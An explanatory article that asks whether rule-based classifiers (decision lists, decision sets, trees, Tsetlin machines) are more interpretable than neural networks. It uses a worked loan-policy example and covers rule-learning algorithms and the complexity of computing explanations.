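# Are Rule-Based Classifiers Built from Propositional Logic More Interpretable than Neural Networks?

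## Rule-based classifiers and the claim that they can be understood

A classifier is a program that assigns each case to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "approve" or "deny" for a loan application, or 0 to 9 for a scanned digit. A rule-based classifier does this with explicit conditions joined by AND, OR and NOT, as in propositional logic. People wrote such rules by hand for the expert systems of the 1970s, but algorithms that learn them from examples are older. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) dates the first one for decision trees to 1963. Neural networks, the usual choice for images and text, contain no such conditions. Advocates of rules hold that a person can understand a rule-based classifier in a way that nobody can understand a neural network, with little or no loss of accuracy. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what "understand"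 means and how many rules there are.

### One loan policy in five formats

A lender might know whether each applicant has a job, has high debt, and has defaulted on a loan before. Each of these is a *feature*, here with the value yes or no. "High debt" presumably began as a sum of money, and turning numbers, words or pixels into yes/no features is called *Booleanisation*. A *literal* is a yes/no feature or its negation, such as "employed" or "NOT employed". A *clause* is one or more literals joined by AND, and a *rule* is a clause together with the class it predicts or votes for. Logic textbooks often use "clause" for literals joined by OR, but Granmo (2018), in *The Tsetlin Machine*, and others who build classifiers use it for AND, which is its meaning here.

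Suppose the lender turns down anyone who has defaulted before, and also anyone who is both out of work and deep in debt. In *disjunctive normal form* (DNF), which is clauses joined by OR, the policy reads:

> Deny if (past default) OR (NOT employed AND high debt).

The formula is true if at least one clause is true, and the order of the clauses doesn't matter. It describes only one class, and anyone for whom it is false gets the loan.

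A *decision list* puts rules in order, and the first one whose clause is true gives the prediction:

1. IF past default THEN deny
2. ELSE IF employed THEN approve
3. ELSE IF high debt THEN deny
4. ELSE approve

This is the same policy, but its rules can no longer be read separately. "IF employed THEN approve" is false as a general statement about this lender, who denies employed applicants with a past default. It holds only for applicants the first rule didn't match. The same is true of real lists, such as one that classifies animals in *Interpretable multiclass classification by MDL-based rule lists* (Proença and van Leeuwen, 2019). Its rule for "gives no milk" leads to "reptile or amphibian". Birds and most fish give no milk either, but earlier rules have already removed them. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) accordingly warns that ordered lists may be harder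 to interpret than plain rules.

In a *decision set* the rules have no order and may predict different classes:

- IF past default THEN deny
- IF NOT employed AND high debt THEN deny
- IF employed AND NOT high debt THEN approve
- If no rule applies, approve

An employed applicant with low debt and a past default now meets the conditions of both a "deny" rule and the "approve" rule. This conflict is called *negative overlap*, and the lender needs a tie-break, here "deny wins", to keep the policy as it was. Rudin, Chen and colleagues use the term "decision set" for a DNF formula, in which every clause leads to the same class, so no such conflict can arise. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva, 2025) uses the term in a wider sense, with a default rule and a tie-break.

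A *decision tree* checks one condition at a time. For example, a tree might first check for a past default and deny any applicant who has one. It then checks the remaining applicants for high debt and approves those without it. Among those with high debt, it approves the employed and denies the rest. Each path from the first check to a decision is a rule, so this tree has four rules, exactly one of which applies to any applicant. Writing out a tree's paths turns it into a decision list, as Rudin and colleagues point out, and a decision list is itself a lopsided tree.

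A *Tsetlin machine* learns many clauses by reward and penalty and predicts by adding up their votes. The three clauses of the decision set reproduce the lender's policy in this format if "employed AND NOT high debt" casts one vote for approval, "NOT employed AND high debt" casts one vote against, "past default" casts two votes against, and the lender approves whenever the total is zero or more. (In Granmo's original design every clause has a single vote, so the machine would hold two copies of "past default"; later versions attach weights.) If "past default" had only one vote, an employed applicant with low debt and a past default would move from a total of −1 to 0 and get the loan, although the wording of every clause would be the same. A voting clause is a piece of evidence, and to get from it to the decision, a reader has to know which other clauses were true and how much each of them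 counted.

A neural network is made of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products, and passes the total through a simple function, such as one that gives 1 above some threshold and 0 below it. A layer consists of many units that take the same inputs with different weights, and its outputs are the inputs of the next layer. Training adjusts the weights until the final outputs fit the examples. No part of the network is a stated condition on named inputs. Granmo compares a clause to one unit in a network's hidden layer, and the two do occupy similar positions. But a clause lists only the inputs it needs, while a unit typically gives some weight to all of its inputs, and units in later layers work on sums that have no names.

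Size matters too, perhaps more. A neural network with one unit can represent the loan policy. The unit adds 2 for a past default, adds 1 for high debt, subtracts 1 for a job, and denies the loan if the total is 1 or more. Anybody can check this network by hand against all eight kinds of applicant, which nobody can do for a network with a million weights.

### What "interpretable" can mean

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that machine-learning papers kept calling models interpretable without defining the term, and that they used it in several different senses. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, a January 2026 comparison of models, still uses Lipton's distinctions to classify the models it compares.

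The most demanding sense is *simulatability*, which means that a person can work out the model's output for a given input by hand in reasonable time. Lipton's strict version requires that the person be able to contemplate the entire model at once. A tree can meet the first requirement but not the second, because its total size can grow much faster than the length of a path. A balanced tree with 1,024 endpoints needs only ten questions for any one applicant, so a clerk could apply it all day without knowing the lender's overall policy. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) makes the related point that when a model has a very large number of rules, even simple ones, a person can't calculate its decision mentally.

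A weaker requirement is that each part of the model make sense by itself. Lipton calls this *decomposability*, and it is where rules look strongest: "NOT employed AND high debt" needs no gloss. It does require inputs that mean something. "Past default" qualifies. "Pixel 212 is dark" barely does, and a clause made of forty such literals is a perfectly explicit statement that few people could put to use. Lipton disqualifies models with anonymous or heavily engineered features on this ground, and observes that neural networks, which tend to take raw inputs, sometimes have the advantage here. (A further sense in the essay, *algorithmic transparency*, concerns the training procedure, for example whether anyone can prove that it settles on a unique answer. It is a property of the learner more than of the finished model.)

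The person affected by a decision often wants only the reason for it, not an explanation of the whole model or its parts. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) distinguishes this local need from the global one. A rejected applicant wants a justification, while a scientist or an auditor looking for bias wants the general pattern. A DNF formula can meet the local need even when it is useless for the global one. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives the example of a lender whose formula for refusals has hundreds of clauses. A refused client needs to see only one true clause, since any true clause is enough for refusal. The example assumes that the lender has to give reasons only for refusals. An approval requires every clause to be false, so no single clause can explain it.

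Finally, a *post hoc explanation* is an account of a model's behaviour that a separate method produces after training. It might be a map of the pixels that most affected the output, a sentence in English, a few similar cases, or a small linear model fitted around one input. Lipton remarks that if humans are interpretable at all, it is in this sense, because people give reasons for their choices without showing how their brains arrived at them. Those reasons can be plausible but false, and so can post hoc explanations of a model.

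Having distinguished these senses, Lipton argues that linear models, rule systems and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable. An unwieldy rule list may be less transparent than a compact neural network, of which the one-unit lender above is a toy example. Anyone who claims that a model is interpretable should therefore first define the term and then show that the model meets the definition.

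### The advocates' case

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, wrote about decisions on bail, parole, medical care and credit. She criticized the practice of building a black box and then training a second model to explain it. She defines a black box as a function that is too complicated for any human to follow or that a company keeps secret.

Rudin's main argument is that a second model built to explain a black box cannot be fully faithful to it. If it were, it would be equal to the black box, and the user could discard the black box and keep the explanation. An explanation that agrees with the black box in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the user cannot tell which cases those are. Better agreement would not solve the problem, because two models can reach the same answers from different features. Suppose a black box predicts rearrest from age and criminal record. Both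 correlate with race in the datasets Rudin has worked with, so a second model that uses race could imitate the black box quite well, and a defendant who read it as an explanation would be misled about why the score was high.

Some of her other points are more mundane. A judge who cannot see that a risk score leaves out the seriousness of the current charge cannot correct for that. If a score depends on 130 typed-in items and each has a 1% chance of a typing error, the score will rest on at least one wrong entry about 73% of the time, assuming the errors are independent.

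Rudin's alternative is to constrain the form of the model from the start, so that people in the field can use it and the model serves as its own explanation. For tables of meaningful features, this usually means using few conditions, on the grounds that people can handle only about seven things at once. She argues that for data of this kind, the trade-off between simplicity and accuracy is largely a myth, because many different models often fit a finite dataset about equally well. If this collection of models, called the *Rashomon set*, is large, it probably includes a simple one. She has since derived a version of the argument from noise in the data, as she told Scallan (2026) in *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*. For certain high-stakes decisions, she suggests a legal rule against using a black box where an interpretable model performs as well.

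Rudin defends small models whose form suits their users, not logic in particular. She accepts short point-scoring systems as readily as rules. For photographs, where a model that looked at only a few pixels would make no sense, she favours neural networks that compare parts of a picture with stored examples.

The developers of the Tsetlin machine make a stronger claim, that the clauses themselves are easy to understand. Granmo introduced the method as solving complex problems with "easy-to-interpret propositional formulas". *Drop Clause* (Sharma, Yadav and colleagues, 2021) calls it natively interpretable, arguing that people are particularly good at understanding flat, short AND-rules, and adds that it natively meets three technical challenges that Rudin had set for the field. Most recently, Thambawita, Halvorsen and Granmo (2026) describe the models in their software library, *torchtsetlin*,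 as "interpretable by construction" and a trained model as a readable rule set. Their demonstration uses twelve yes/no features and twenty clauses, and the sample output includes "IF x0 AND NOT x1 THEN 1".

That rule is readable, but the same library's benchmark settings for handwritten digits call for 2,000 clauses per class. The construction guarantees that each clause is a conjunction but doesn't limit its length. Some of the method's own developers, Abeyrathna, Abouzeid and colleagues (2023), acknowledge in *Building Concise Logical Patterns by Constraining Tsetlin Machine Clause Size* that large pools of clauses tend to produce clauses with many literals, which are less interpretable, and they propose a soft cap on length. The argument from human psychology depends heavily on the rules being flat and short.

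### The sceptics' reply

Sceptics accept that a person can read a clause, but they deny that the logical form guarantees a short or even correct explanation.

*Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) gives an example of a simple boundary that takes many rules to express. Points on a plane belong to one class above the line y = x and to another below it. A single weighted sum, y minus x, would capture this boundary, but an ordinary decision tree can compare only one coordinate at a time with a fixed number. It therefore has to approximate the diagonal with a staircase, and each step adds more rules. Each rule is easy to understand, but none contains the idea "y is larger than x", and the whole collection is about as informative to a person as the weights of a neural network.

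The loan policy illustrates the problem with correctness. For an applicant with no past default, no job and high debt, the tree's path to "deny" contains three literals. The first is redundant, because the lender would also have refused an applicant with a past default, no job and high debt. *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) treats such redundancy as the main reason not to accept a tree path as an explanation. The extra literals make the explanation longer than necessary, though still true. Decision lists can instead give too few literals. An approved applicant with a job meets rule 2, whose only literal is "employed", but having a job does not guarantee the loan. The full reason is "employed AND NOT past default", and the second literal comes from a rule that did not apply. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) raises both concerns about decision lists, surplus literals and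 incorrect reasons. In a decision set, the danger is negative overlap, because an applicant can satisfy an "approve" rule and still not get the loan.

Siala and colleagues accept that rules are easier to understand than other models, but conclude that, in general, someone still has to compute the explanation. They call for an *abductive explanation*, a minimal set of the input's feature values that guarantees the prediction whatever the other features are. They add that a person can read a correct reason directly from a decision set if the set has no negative overlap, but that this reason can be minimal only if the rules contain no redundant literals.

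The two camps are therefore closer than their papers' titles suggest. Rudin asks for models with very few conditions, where surplus and overlap can do little harm, and Siala and colleagues ask for models without surplus and overlap. They still disagree about rule-based models as people learn and use them in practice, and about how much a reader may infer from a clause that is true.

### Evidence that could settle it

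Doshi-Velez and Kim rank the ways of testing claims that a model is interpretable by how close they come to real use. The most direct is to give experts a model in their own work, such as doctors making diagnoses, and see whether they do better. An easier way is to give lay people a simplified task, such as predicting the model's output for a new input or saying how the input would have to differ for the output to change. The easiest involves no people and measures a proxy, such as the number of rules, which is useful only if earlier experiments have shown that the proxy tracks understanding.

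Proofs require no human participants. They can establish how long an explanation may get, or how hard it is to find, for every model of a given format, but the worst case may be rare in practice. Experiments with readers measure understanding directly, but only for models of the sizes tested, so a result for five rules is weak evidence about five thousand. Benchmark comparisons test the other half of the advocates' claim, which concerns how much accuracy is lost. They are most useful when they also report how many rules the accurate model needed, since the accurate model may not be the readable one. Experiments with deliberately corrupted data can show whether simple rules remain accurate under noise, and whether noise narrows the gap between simple and complex models.

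Reports from hospitals, courts and engineering firms come closest to showing how interpretability affects real decisions, though they seldom include a comparison group. The claim that rule-based classifiers are more interpretable than neural networks also depends on how well researchers can interpret the networks, so any progress there shrinks the advantage of rules.

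## How logical clauses are learned from data

The learning algorithm largely determines how many rules a classifier has, how long they are, and how they should be read.

### From measurements to yes/no features

Most rule learners need yes/no features, so someone has to choose thresholds for numeric data. Qiao, Wang and Lin (2021), in *Learning Accurate and Interpretable Decision Rule Sets from Neural Networks*, compare a person's age with 25, 50 and 75. A 30-year-old gets "no" for "age ≤ 25" and "yes" for "age ≤ 50" and "age ≤ 75". Colour becomes a separate yes/no feature for each possible colour. Blakely and Granmo (2020), in *Closed-Form Expressions for Global and Local Interpretation of Tsetlin Machines*, use "at least" instead of "at most": with thresholds from 1 to 10, the value 5.5 becomes five yeses and then five noes. They recommend placing the thresholds closer together where the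 data are dense.

These choices determine what a reader will later see. A literal such as "Age ≤ 50" is easy to understand. In one experiment, however, Granmo deliberately made a flower-classification task harder by converting four measurements into 16 binary digits. Each literal then refers to a single digit of a measurement such as petal length, which is not how botanists describe flowers. Software can at least keep the labels attached. The library by Thambawita and colleagues prints "worst_perimeter>=105.9" where a bare clause would contain "x37".

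### Growing one rule at a time

RIPPER, which Cohen (1995) presented in *Fast Effective Rule Induction*, is a greedy algorithm: it makes the choice that looks best at each step. Suppose the lender from the previous section wants rules for "deny" and has a file of past decisions. RIPPER randomly puts two-thirds of the cases into a growing set and the rest into a pruning set. It starts with an empty clause and adds whichever condition best separates denied from approved applicants in the growing set. Then it adds another, and continues until the clause covers no approved applicant there. (It picks thresholds for numbers along the way, so it needs no separate Booleanisation.)

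A clause grown this way probably fits some patterns that occur in the growing set only by chance. RIPPER therefore tries deleting conditions from the end of the clause and keeps the version with the highest value of (p − n)/(p + n) on the pruning set. Here p is the number of denied applicants the clause covers, and n is the number of approved ones. RIPPER then adds the pruned clause to the rule set, removes every applicant it covers from the data, and starts again on the rest.

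The pruning measure affects which rules are learned. RIPPER's predecessor, IREP, in effect maximised p − n, the number of correct cases minus the number of wrong ones. It therefore preferred a rule with 2,000 correct cases and 1,000 wrong ones to a rule with 1,000 correct cases and one wrong one. RIPPER's measure gives these rules scores of 0.33 and 0.998, so it prefers the second. On a logical formula with only three clauses, IREP had an error rate of 9.5% whether it saw 100 or 100,000 noise-free examples. The algorithm learned the formula after Cohen changed the pruning measure and the stopping rule.

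The new stopping rule is based on the number of bits needed to write down the rules plus the number needed to describe the training cases given those rules. RIPPER stops adding rules when this total is more than 64 bits above the lowest total so far, or when no "deny" cases are left. It then goes back over the rules. For each one, it grows a replacement from nothing and a revision from the existing rule, and keeps whichever of the existing rule, the replacement and the revision gives the lowest total.

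With two of these passes, RIPPER matched or beat C4.5rules, an established system that extracts rules from decision trees, on 22 of 37 benchmark problems. It also processed 500,000 noisy examples in 61 minutes of processor time, while Cohen extrapolated that C4.5rules would need 79 years.

For two classes, RIPPER produces a DNF formula. For more classes, it learns rules for the rarest class, removes the cases they cover, and moves on to the next rarest, with the most common class as the default. The reader then has to consider the classes in that order, as in a decision list. RIPPER builds and revises its rules one by one, so a shorter or more accurate set may exist.

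### Searching for the best short list

CORELS, the algorithm in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017), does offer a guarantee. It looks for the decision list with the lowest value of

> share of training cases the list gets wrong + λ × number of rules

where λ is a penalty that the user sets. Take 1,000 past applications and λ = 0.01. A list of three rules with 120 errors scores 0.12 + 0.03 = 0.15. A list of five rules with 110 errors scores 0.11 + 0.05 = 0.16, so the shorter list wins. In other words, an additional rule has to remove more than ten errors to be worth its place.

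With 300 candidate rules, there are more than two trillion ordered lists of five, too many to check individually. CORELS therefore arranges the lists in a tree, as *Learning Fair Rule Lists* (2019) describes. Each node is the beginning of a list, and each branch adds one rule from a pool mined from the data beforehand. Later rules in a decision list cannot undo the errors of earlier ones, so CORELS can reject some lists without checking them. Suppose the best list so far scores 0.15, and a two-rule beginning has already misclassified 140 applicants. Every list with that beginning will score at least 0.16 (0.14 for the errors plus 0.02 for the two rules), so CORELS can discard them all.

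Other bounds shrink the tree further. A rule that captures fewer than ten of the 1,000 applicants can't correct enough errors to offset its penalty, so no optimal list contains it. If two beginnings of the same length capture the same applicants, perhaps because they contain the same rules in a different order, CORELS needs to extend only the more accurate one. On datasets with hundreds of candidate rules and thousands of cases, CORELS usually found the optimal list within seconds and took up to about ten minutes to prove that no better one existed.

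"Optimal" here means optimal on the training data, for the chosen λ, among lists made from the candidate rules. Qiao and colleagues object to mining candidates in advance because the best combination may need a rule that is not among them. Still, of the methods in this section, CORELS addresses the number of rules most directly, because the user sets how much accuracy a rule must add.

### Networks whose units are rules

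Qiao and colleagues avoid the candidate pool by training a neural network of a very restricted shape. The units in its first layer act as clauses. A unit takes yes/no inputs x with weights w and computes

> y = (sum of w·x over all inputs) − (sum of the positive weights) + 1

and it switches on only if y is exactly 1. This happens when every input with a positive weight is 1 and every input with a negative weight is 0.

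For example, a unit might have the weights −0.8 for "employed", 1.3 for "high debt" and 0 for "past default". For an unemployed applicant with high debt, y = 1.3 − 1.3 + 1 = 1, and the unit is on. The unit is off if the applicant has high debt and a job (y = 0.2) or has neither (y = −0.3). It therefore represents the clause "NOT employed AND high debt". Only the signs of the weights matter, so −5 and 0.01 would give the same clause. A positive weight includes the feature, a negative weight includes its negation, and a zero weight leaves the feature out. The second layer is a single unit that switches on if at least one selected clause is on, so the whole network is a DNF formula.

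Neural networks normally learn by gradient descent, which adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. This doesn't work for a unit that is either on or off, because a small adjustment usually leaves its output unchanged. Qiao and colleagues therefore compute the gradient during training as though the on/off step weren't there, within certain limits. They also penalise the number of rules plus the total number of conditions, and alternate between training the layer that forms the clauses and the layer that selects among them.

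The accuracy of these networks was within about three percentage points of an ordinary deep network's on the datasets tested. The penalty didn't always produce short rules, though. On census data, the model averaged 86 rules and conditions in total, with 13.5 conditions per rule, or roughly six rules. Six rules are manageable, but a conjunction of thirteen or fourteen conditions is well beyond the seven or so items that Rudin thinks people can handle at once.

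### The Tsetlin machine

The Tsetlin machine learns clauses using Tsetlin automata rather than gradients or a search over lists. M. L. Tsetlin devised the automaton in the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. It is a counter that chooses between two actions, here "include this literal in this clause" and "exclude it". With 100 states per action, states 1 to 100 mean "exclude" and states 101 to 200 mean "include". A reward moves the counter one step away from the middle, and a penalty moves it one step towards the middle and eventually across. Each literal has a separate automaton in each clause. Twelve features have 24 literals, so a machine with 20 clauses has 480 automata, and in the original design the machine learns only their states.

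Half the clauses have positive polarity and vote for the class when they are true, while the other half have negative polarity and vote against it when they are true. The *vote sum* v is the number of positive clauses that are true minus the number of negative clauses that are true, and the machine predicts the class if v is zero or more. With several classes, each class has its own clauses, and the machine predicts the one with the largest vote sum.

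Training takes one example at a time. If the example belongs to the class, positive clauses may receive *Type I feedback*, which makes a clause more like the example, and negative clauses may receive *Type II feedback*, which makes a wrongly true clause false. For an example outside the class, the two swap roles. A clause that receives feedback changes as follows:

| Clause | Literal | Type I feedback | Type II feedback |
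|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | towards "include" with probability (s − 1)/s | no change |
| true | false | towards "exclude" with probability 1/s | towards "include" with certainty |
| false | either | towards "exclude" with probability 1/s | no change |

The entry under Type II makes sense because a clause joins its literals with AND, so including a single literal that is false for the example makes the whole clause false for it.

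The parameter T and the vote sum v, which is clipped to the range from −T to T, determine how often clauses receive feedback. Each clause receives feedback with probability (T − v)/(2T) for an example of the class and (T + v)/(2T) for any other example. With T = 15 and v = 5, these probabilities are 1/3 and 2/3. The second is higher because a positive sum is a mistake for an example outside the class. Once the sum for a pattern in the class reaches T, clauses receive no more feedback from examples of that pattern, which leaves other clauses free to learn other patterns.

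The parameter s controls how specific clauses become. With s = 3.9, the probabilities in the table are 2.9/3.9, about 0.74, and 1/3.9, about 0.26. Let q be the share of the class's examples for which the clause and a given literal are both true. Under Type I feedback, the literal's counter tends to rise if 0.74 × q is greater than 0.26 × (1 − q), which happens when q is above about 0.26, or 1/s in general. A clause can therefore keep adding literals until it matches only about 1/s of the class, so a larger s allows longer clauses for rarer patterns.

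*On the Equivalence of the Weighted Tsetlin Machine and the Perceptron* (Sharma, Granmo and Jiao, 2022) lists a dozen clauses learned from the iris flower data for each of two values of the parameter s. These clauses average about four literals at s = 10 and about two at s = 2. Machines with both settings reached 95% accuracy, though s = 2 required more passes through the data. The user can thus shorten clauses, but only indirectly, by lowering s.

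### Exclusive or, by hand

A hallway light with a switch at each end can be wired so that it is on when exactly one switch is up. This relation, called exclusive or (XOR), is a standard test because you can't predict the light from one switch without knowing the position of the other. It is difficult for a greedy learner such as RIPPER because "left up" covers equal shares of the "on" and "off" cases, so it scores no better as a first condition than an irrelevant feature.

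Granmo trained a machine with 20 clauses, T = 15 and s = 3.9 on XOR data with ten irrelevant features and many wrong labels. Four of its clauses, translated into switches, were:

| Clause | Vote when true |
|---|---|
| left up AND NOT right up | +1 |
| NOT left up AND right up | +1 |
| left up AND right up | −1 |
| NOT left up AND NOT right up | −1 |

If the left switch is up and the right one down, only the top clause is true, the sum is +1, and the prediction is "on". If both are up, the sum is −1 and the prediction is "off". Without the negative clauses, the sum for two raised switches would be 0, which counts as "on", so the prediction would be wrong.

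Here is how such a clause can arise from noise-free examples. Suppose that part-way through training a positive clause consists only of "left up". The next example has the left switch up, the right switch down and the light on, and the vote sum is 5. The clause receives Type I feedback with probability 1/3. It is true for this example, so if it does receive feedback, its counters may move like this:

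| Literal | State before | In this example | State after a move | Probability of the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left up | 104 (included) | true | 105 | 0.74 |
| NOT right up | 100 (excluded) | true | 101 (included) | 0.74 |
| right up | 80 (excluded) | false | 79 | 0.26 |
| NOT left up | 60 (excluded) | false | 59 | 0.26 |

The chance that this one example turns the clause into "left up AND NOT right up" is 1/3 × 0.74, or about 1 in 4.

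An example with both switches up and the light off could have the same effect. The clause "left up" is wrongly true for this example, and at a vote sum of 5 it receives Type II feedback with probability 2/3. If it does, "NOT right up" always moves from 100 to 101, which adds it to the clause and makes the clause false for this example. "NOT left up" also moves up, from 60 to 61. This move is unhelpful because a clause with both "left up" and "NOT left up" can never be true, but 61 is still far from inclusion, and Type I feedback will tend to push the counter back down.

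Jiao, Zhang and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Convergence of Tsetlin Machines for the XOR Operator* that the process can learn XOR. They studied the smallest possible machine, with two positive clauses and two states per automaton. Its eight automata have 2⁸ = 256 possible configurations. With T = 1 and s = 10, they calculated the probability of moving from each configuration to every other, and found that only two are permanent. In one, the first clause is "left up AND NOT right up" and the second is "NOT left up AND right up". In the other, the clauses are swapped. Given unlimited examples, the machine reaches one of these two with probability 1 from any other configuration.

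The machine stays there because neither kind of example changes its clauses. For every "on" example, exactly one clause is true, so v equals T and feedback stops. For every "off" example, both clauses are false, and Type II feedback does not change a false clause.

Granmo argued in 2018 that the clauses of the best formula are the only stable result of training, and sketched a proof that the machine reaches them. But in 2022 Sharma and colleagues, including Granmo, still described the general claim, for more than two inputs, as a conjecture supported by simulations.

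### Votes, weights and the perceptron

The first architecture in Granmo's paper joined its clauses by OR, which made the machine a DNF formula. He then replaced OR with the vote sum to cope better with noise and untidy real data. The cost to the reader, as in the loan example, is that no single clause decides any more. With T = 15, feedback continues until the correct side is 15 votes ahead, so a confident prediction rests on at least 15 clauses. (In Granmo's XOR machine, which had only 20 clauses in all, the lead could never get that large, so feedback never stopped altogether.)

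Individual clauses also don't have to be accurate. In the weighted version of the machine, a clause gains 1 in weight when it is true for an example it should match and has been selected for feedback. It loses 1, down to a minimum of zero, when it is true for an example it shouldn't match. Sharma and colleagues explain that imprecise clauses end up with low weights and have to work in combination, while precise ones get high weights and can work more independently. A clause with a low weight may well be false as a general rule, so it would be a mistake to read it as "IF this THEN that", even though the software prints it in that form.

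Sharma and colleagues also show that these weight changes match those of a perceptron, the single-unit neural network that Rosenblatt described in 1958. After an error, a perceptron adds its inputs to its weights or subtracts them. If the inputs are clause outputs, which are 0 or 1, this changes the weight of each true clause by 1 and leaves the other weights unchanged, as in the weighted Tsetlin machine.

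Calling this an "equivalence" slightly overstates the result. A standard perceptron changes its weights only after a mistake, whereas a Tsetlin machine may also change them after a correct prediction if the margin is small. The perceptron's guarantees also assume fixed inputs, but clauses keep changing during training. Most importantly, the result covers only the weights, not how the machine learns its clauses.

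A weighted Tsetlin machine has the same overall form as a neural network with one hidden layer, except that each hidden unit is a clause, which narrows the contrast between the two. A reader can see exactly what is being added but still has to work out the sum. The network of Qiao and colleagues learns by gradient descent, yet it produces a plain DNF formula that requires no addition. The training method is therefore a poor guide to whether people can read the resulting model.

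### Reading a trained machine

The obvious way to read a Tsetlin machine is to list its clauses. Sharma and colleagues do this for the iris flowers: they take the ten positive clauses with the highest weights for each class, join them by OR, and simplify. The result for class 1 is pleasantly short:

> x10 OR x14 OR x15 OR x3

But the formula for class 3 begins "NOT x10 OR NOT x11", and the one for class 2 includes "NOT x14". An input for which x10 is true while x11 and x14 are false satisfies all three formulas. The machine assigns a single class by comparing vote sums. The formulas can't, because they leave out the weights, the negative clauses and every clause below the top ten. They summarise the model, but nobody could use them to predict its output reliably.

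Newer Tsetlin machines can make even a single clause hard to read. In *The Tsetlin Machine Goes Deep*, Granmo, Abdelwahab and colleagues (2026) let clauses refer to what other clauses matched nearby. Their smallest example looks for three consecutive A's in a string of five letters, and has four clauses with a weight for each answer. For "BAAAE", only one clause is true, and its weights of −5 for "no" and 6 for "yes" make the answer "yes". To find out what a clause requires, the reader has to trace its references back to the letters. One of the four turns out to require that the next letter both be an A and not be an A, so it can never be true, even though it is listed with weights like the others.

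Blakely and Granmo accept that inspecting clauses individually doesn't necessarily scale to problems that need thousands of them. They propose importance scores calculated directly from the clauses. A literal's global score is the number of positive clauses that contain it, divided by the total number of clauses. Its local score counts only those positive clauses that are true for a particular input. If a measurement was split into several yes/no features, its score is the sum of those features' scores. Because the scores only require counting, they can be calculated at any point during training.

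Blakely and Granmo compared the global scores with SHAP, a popular post hoc method that estimates how much each feature contributed to a prediction and works with any kind of model. On breast-cancer data with 30 features, both methods gave most of the top ten features similar relative importance, although the feature that SHAP ranked first, the largest perimeter, was not among the machine's strongest. This is only weak evidence that the scores are right, because they applied SHAP to a different model, a collection of decision trees. The comparison mostly shows that two accurate models relied on similar measurements.

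The global scores record which literals occur but not how they are combined, so two machines that give opposite answers for every input can have identical scores. In the hallway light example, each of the four literals appears in one positive clause out of four clauses in total, so each has a global score of 1/4. If the light is rewired to be on when the switches agree, the positive clauses become "left up AND right up" and "NOT left up AND NOT right up", and every literal again scores 1/4. For a machine with thousands of clauses, the reader therefore gets a ranking of features rather than a set of rules. This ranking is much like the one SHAP would give for a neural network, with the advantage that it is an exact count of what is in the model.

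## Proofs about how hard a rule-based prediction is to explain

The rule that applied can be the wrong explanation for a rule-based prediction, as in the loan policy example. Logicians and complexity theorists have worked out when the rule is a correct explanation, and how much computation it takes to find a correct reason when it isn't.

### What a correct reason is

Let κ be a classifier and v an input for which it predicts class c. A set A of features is *sufficient* for this prediction if

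> every input x that agrees with v on all features in A also has κ(x) = c.

An abductive explanation is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient as soon as it loses any of its features.

Here is a small decision list:

1. IF x1 AND x3 THEN 0
2. ELSE IF x2 THEN 1
3. ELSE 0

For the input x1 = 0, x2 = 1, x3 = 1, rule 1 doesn't apply and rule 2 predicts 1. Rule 2 tests only x2, but x2 = 1 alone doesn't guarantee the prediction, because if x1 were 1, rule 1 would apply and predict 0. Together, x1 = 0 and x2 = 1 do guarantee it, because x1 = 0 blocks rule 1 whatever x3 is, and x2 = 1 then triggers rule 2. Both features are needed, so {x1, x2} is an abductive explanation, and it is the only one for this input.

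When x1 = 1, x2 = 0 and x3 = 1, Rule 1 applies and predicts 0, and its two features form an abductive explanation. But the shortest abductive explanation is {x2}, because x2 = 0 prevents the only rule that can predict 1 from applying.

Sufficiency is hard to check because it must hold for every input that agrees with v on A. If 20 yes/no features lie outside A, there are about a million such inputs. A program that can check sufficiency quickly can also find an abductive explanation quickly, by starting with all the features and discarding each one if the rest still suffice. This doesn't always give the shortest explanation. In the last example, discarding x2 first leads to {x1, x3}, while discarding x1 first leads to {x2}.

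Complexity theory sorts such tasks into classes:

- **P** contains the problems that some algorithm can solve in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as n² or n³.
- A problem is **NP-hard** if a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for every puzzle whose solutions are quick to check, which hardly anyone believes to be possible (the question "does P equal NP?" is still open).
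- **Sigma-2**, written Σ₂, contains problems of the form "is there a choice such that, whatever happens next, some easily checked condition holds?", and the hardest of these are probably harder than anything in NP.

"Is there a set of at most five features that guarantees this prediction, whatever the other features are?" has the Σ₂ form.

### Ranking models by the difficulty of explaining them

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) uses these classes to define "more interpretable". For a given question about predictions, one type of model is more interpretable than another if answering the question is in a lower complexity class for the first type and is hard for a higher class for the second.

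They introduce their questions with a journal that lets a program reject papers. An author might ask for the smallest change that would get the paper accepted. Or the author might want a sufficient reason, such as "more than 10 pages and a font smaller than 11 points", which leads to rejection whatever the paper says. A third kind of answer is a frequency: the journal accepts one in 20 papers that don't cite it. The results were:

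| Question | Decision trees | One linear unit | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set of features sufficient? | P | P | NP-hard |
| What is the smallest change that alters the prediction? | P | P | NP-hard |
| What is the shortest sufficient set? | NP-hard | P | Σ₂-hard |
| How many inputs with these values get class 1? | P | #P-hard | #P-hard |

#P is the counting counterpart of NP, and theorists believe it is harder than Σ₂. Every question is easier to answer for trees than for neural networks, and all but the last are easier for linear units than for neural networks. Neither trees nor linear units are easier overall.

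The one-unit lender illustrates the column for linear units. It adds 2 for a past default, adds 1 for high debt, subtracts 1 for a job, and refuses at a total of 1 or more. Consider an applicant with a past default, high debt and no job. The past default counts most towards refusal, so we can fix it and assume the most favourable values for the other features, low debt and a job. The total is 2 − 1 = 1, which still means refusal, so "past default" is the shortest sufficient reason. This method works for any single unit because the effects of the features add up. In a tree, the effect of one feature depends on the others, and finding the shortest reason is NP-hard.

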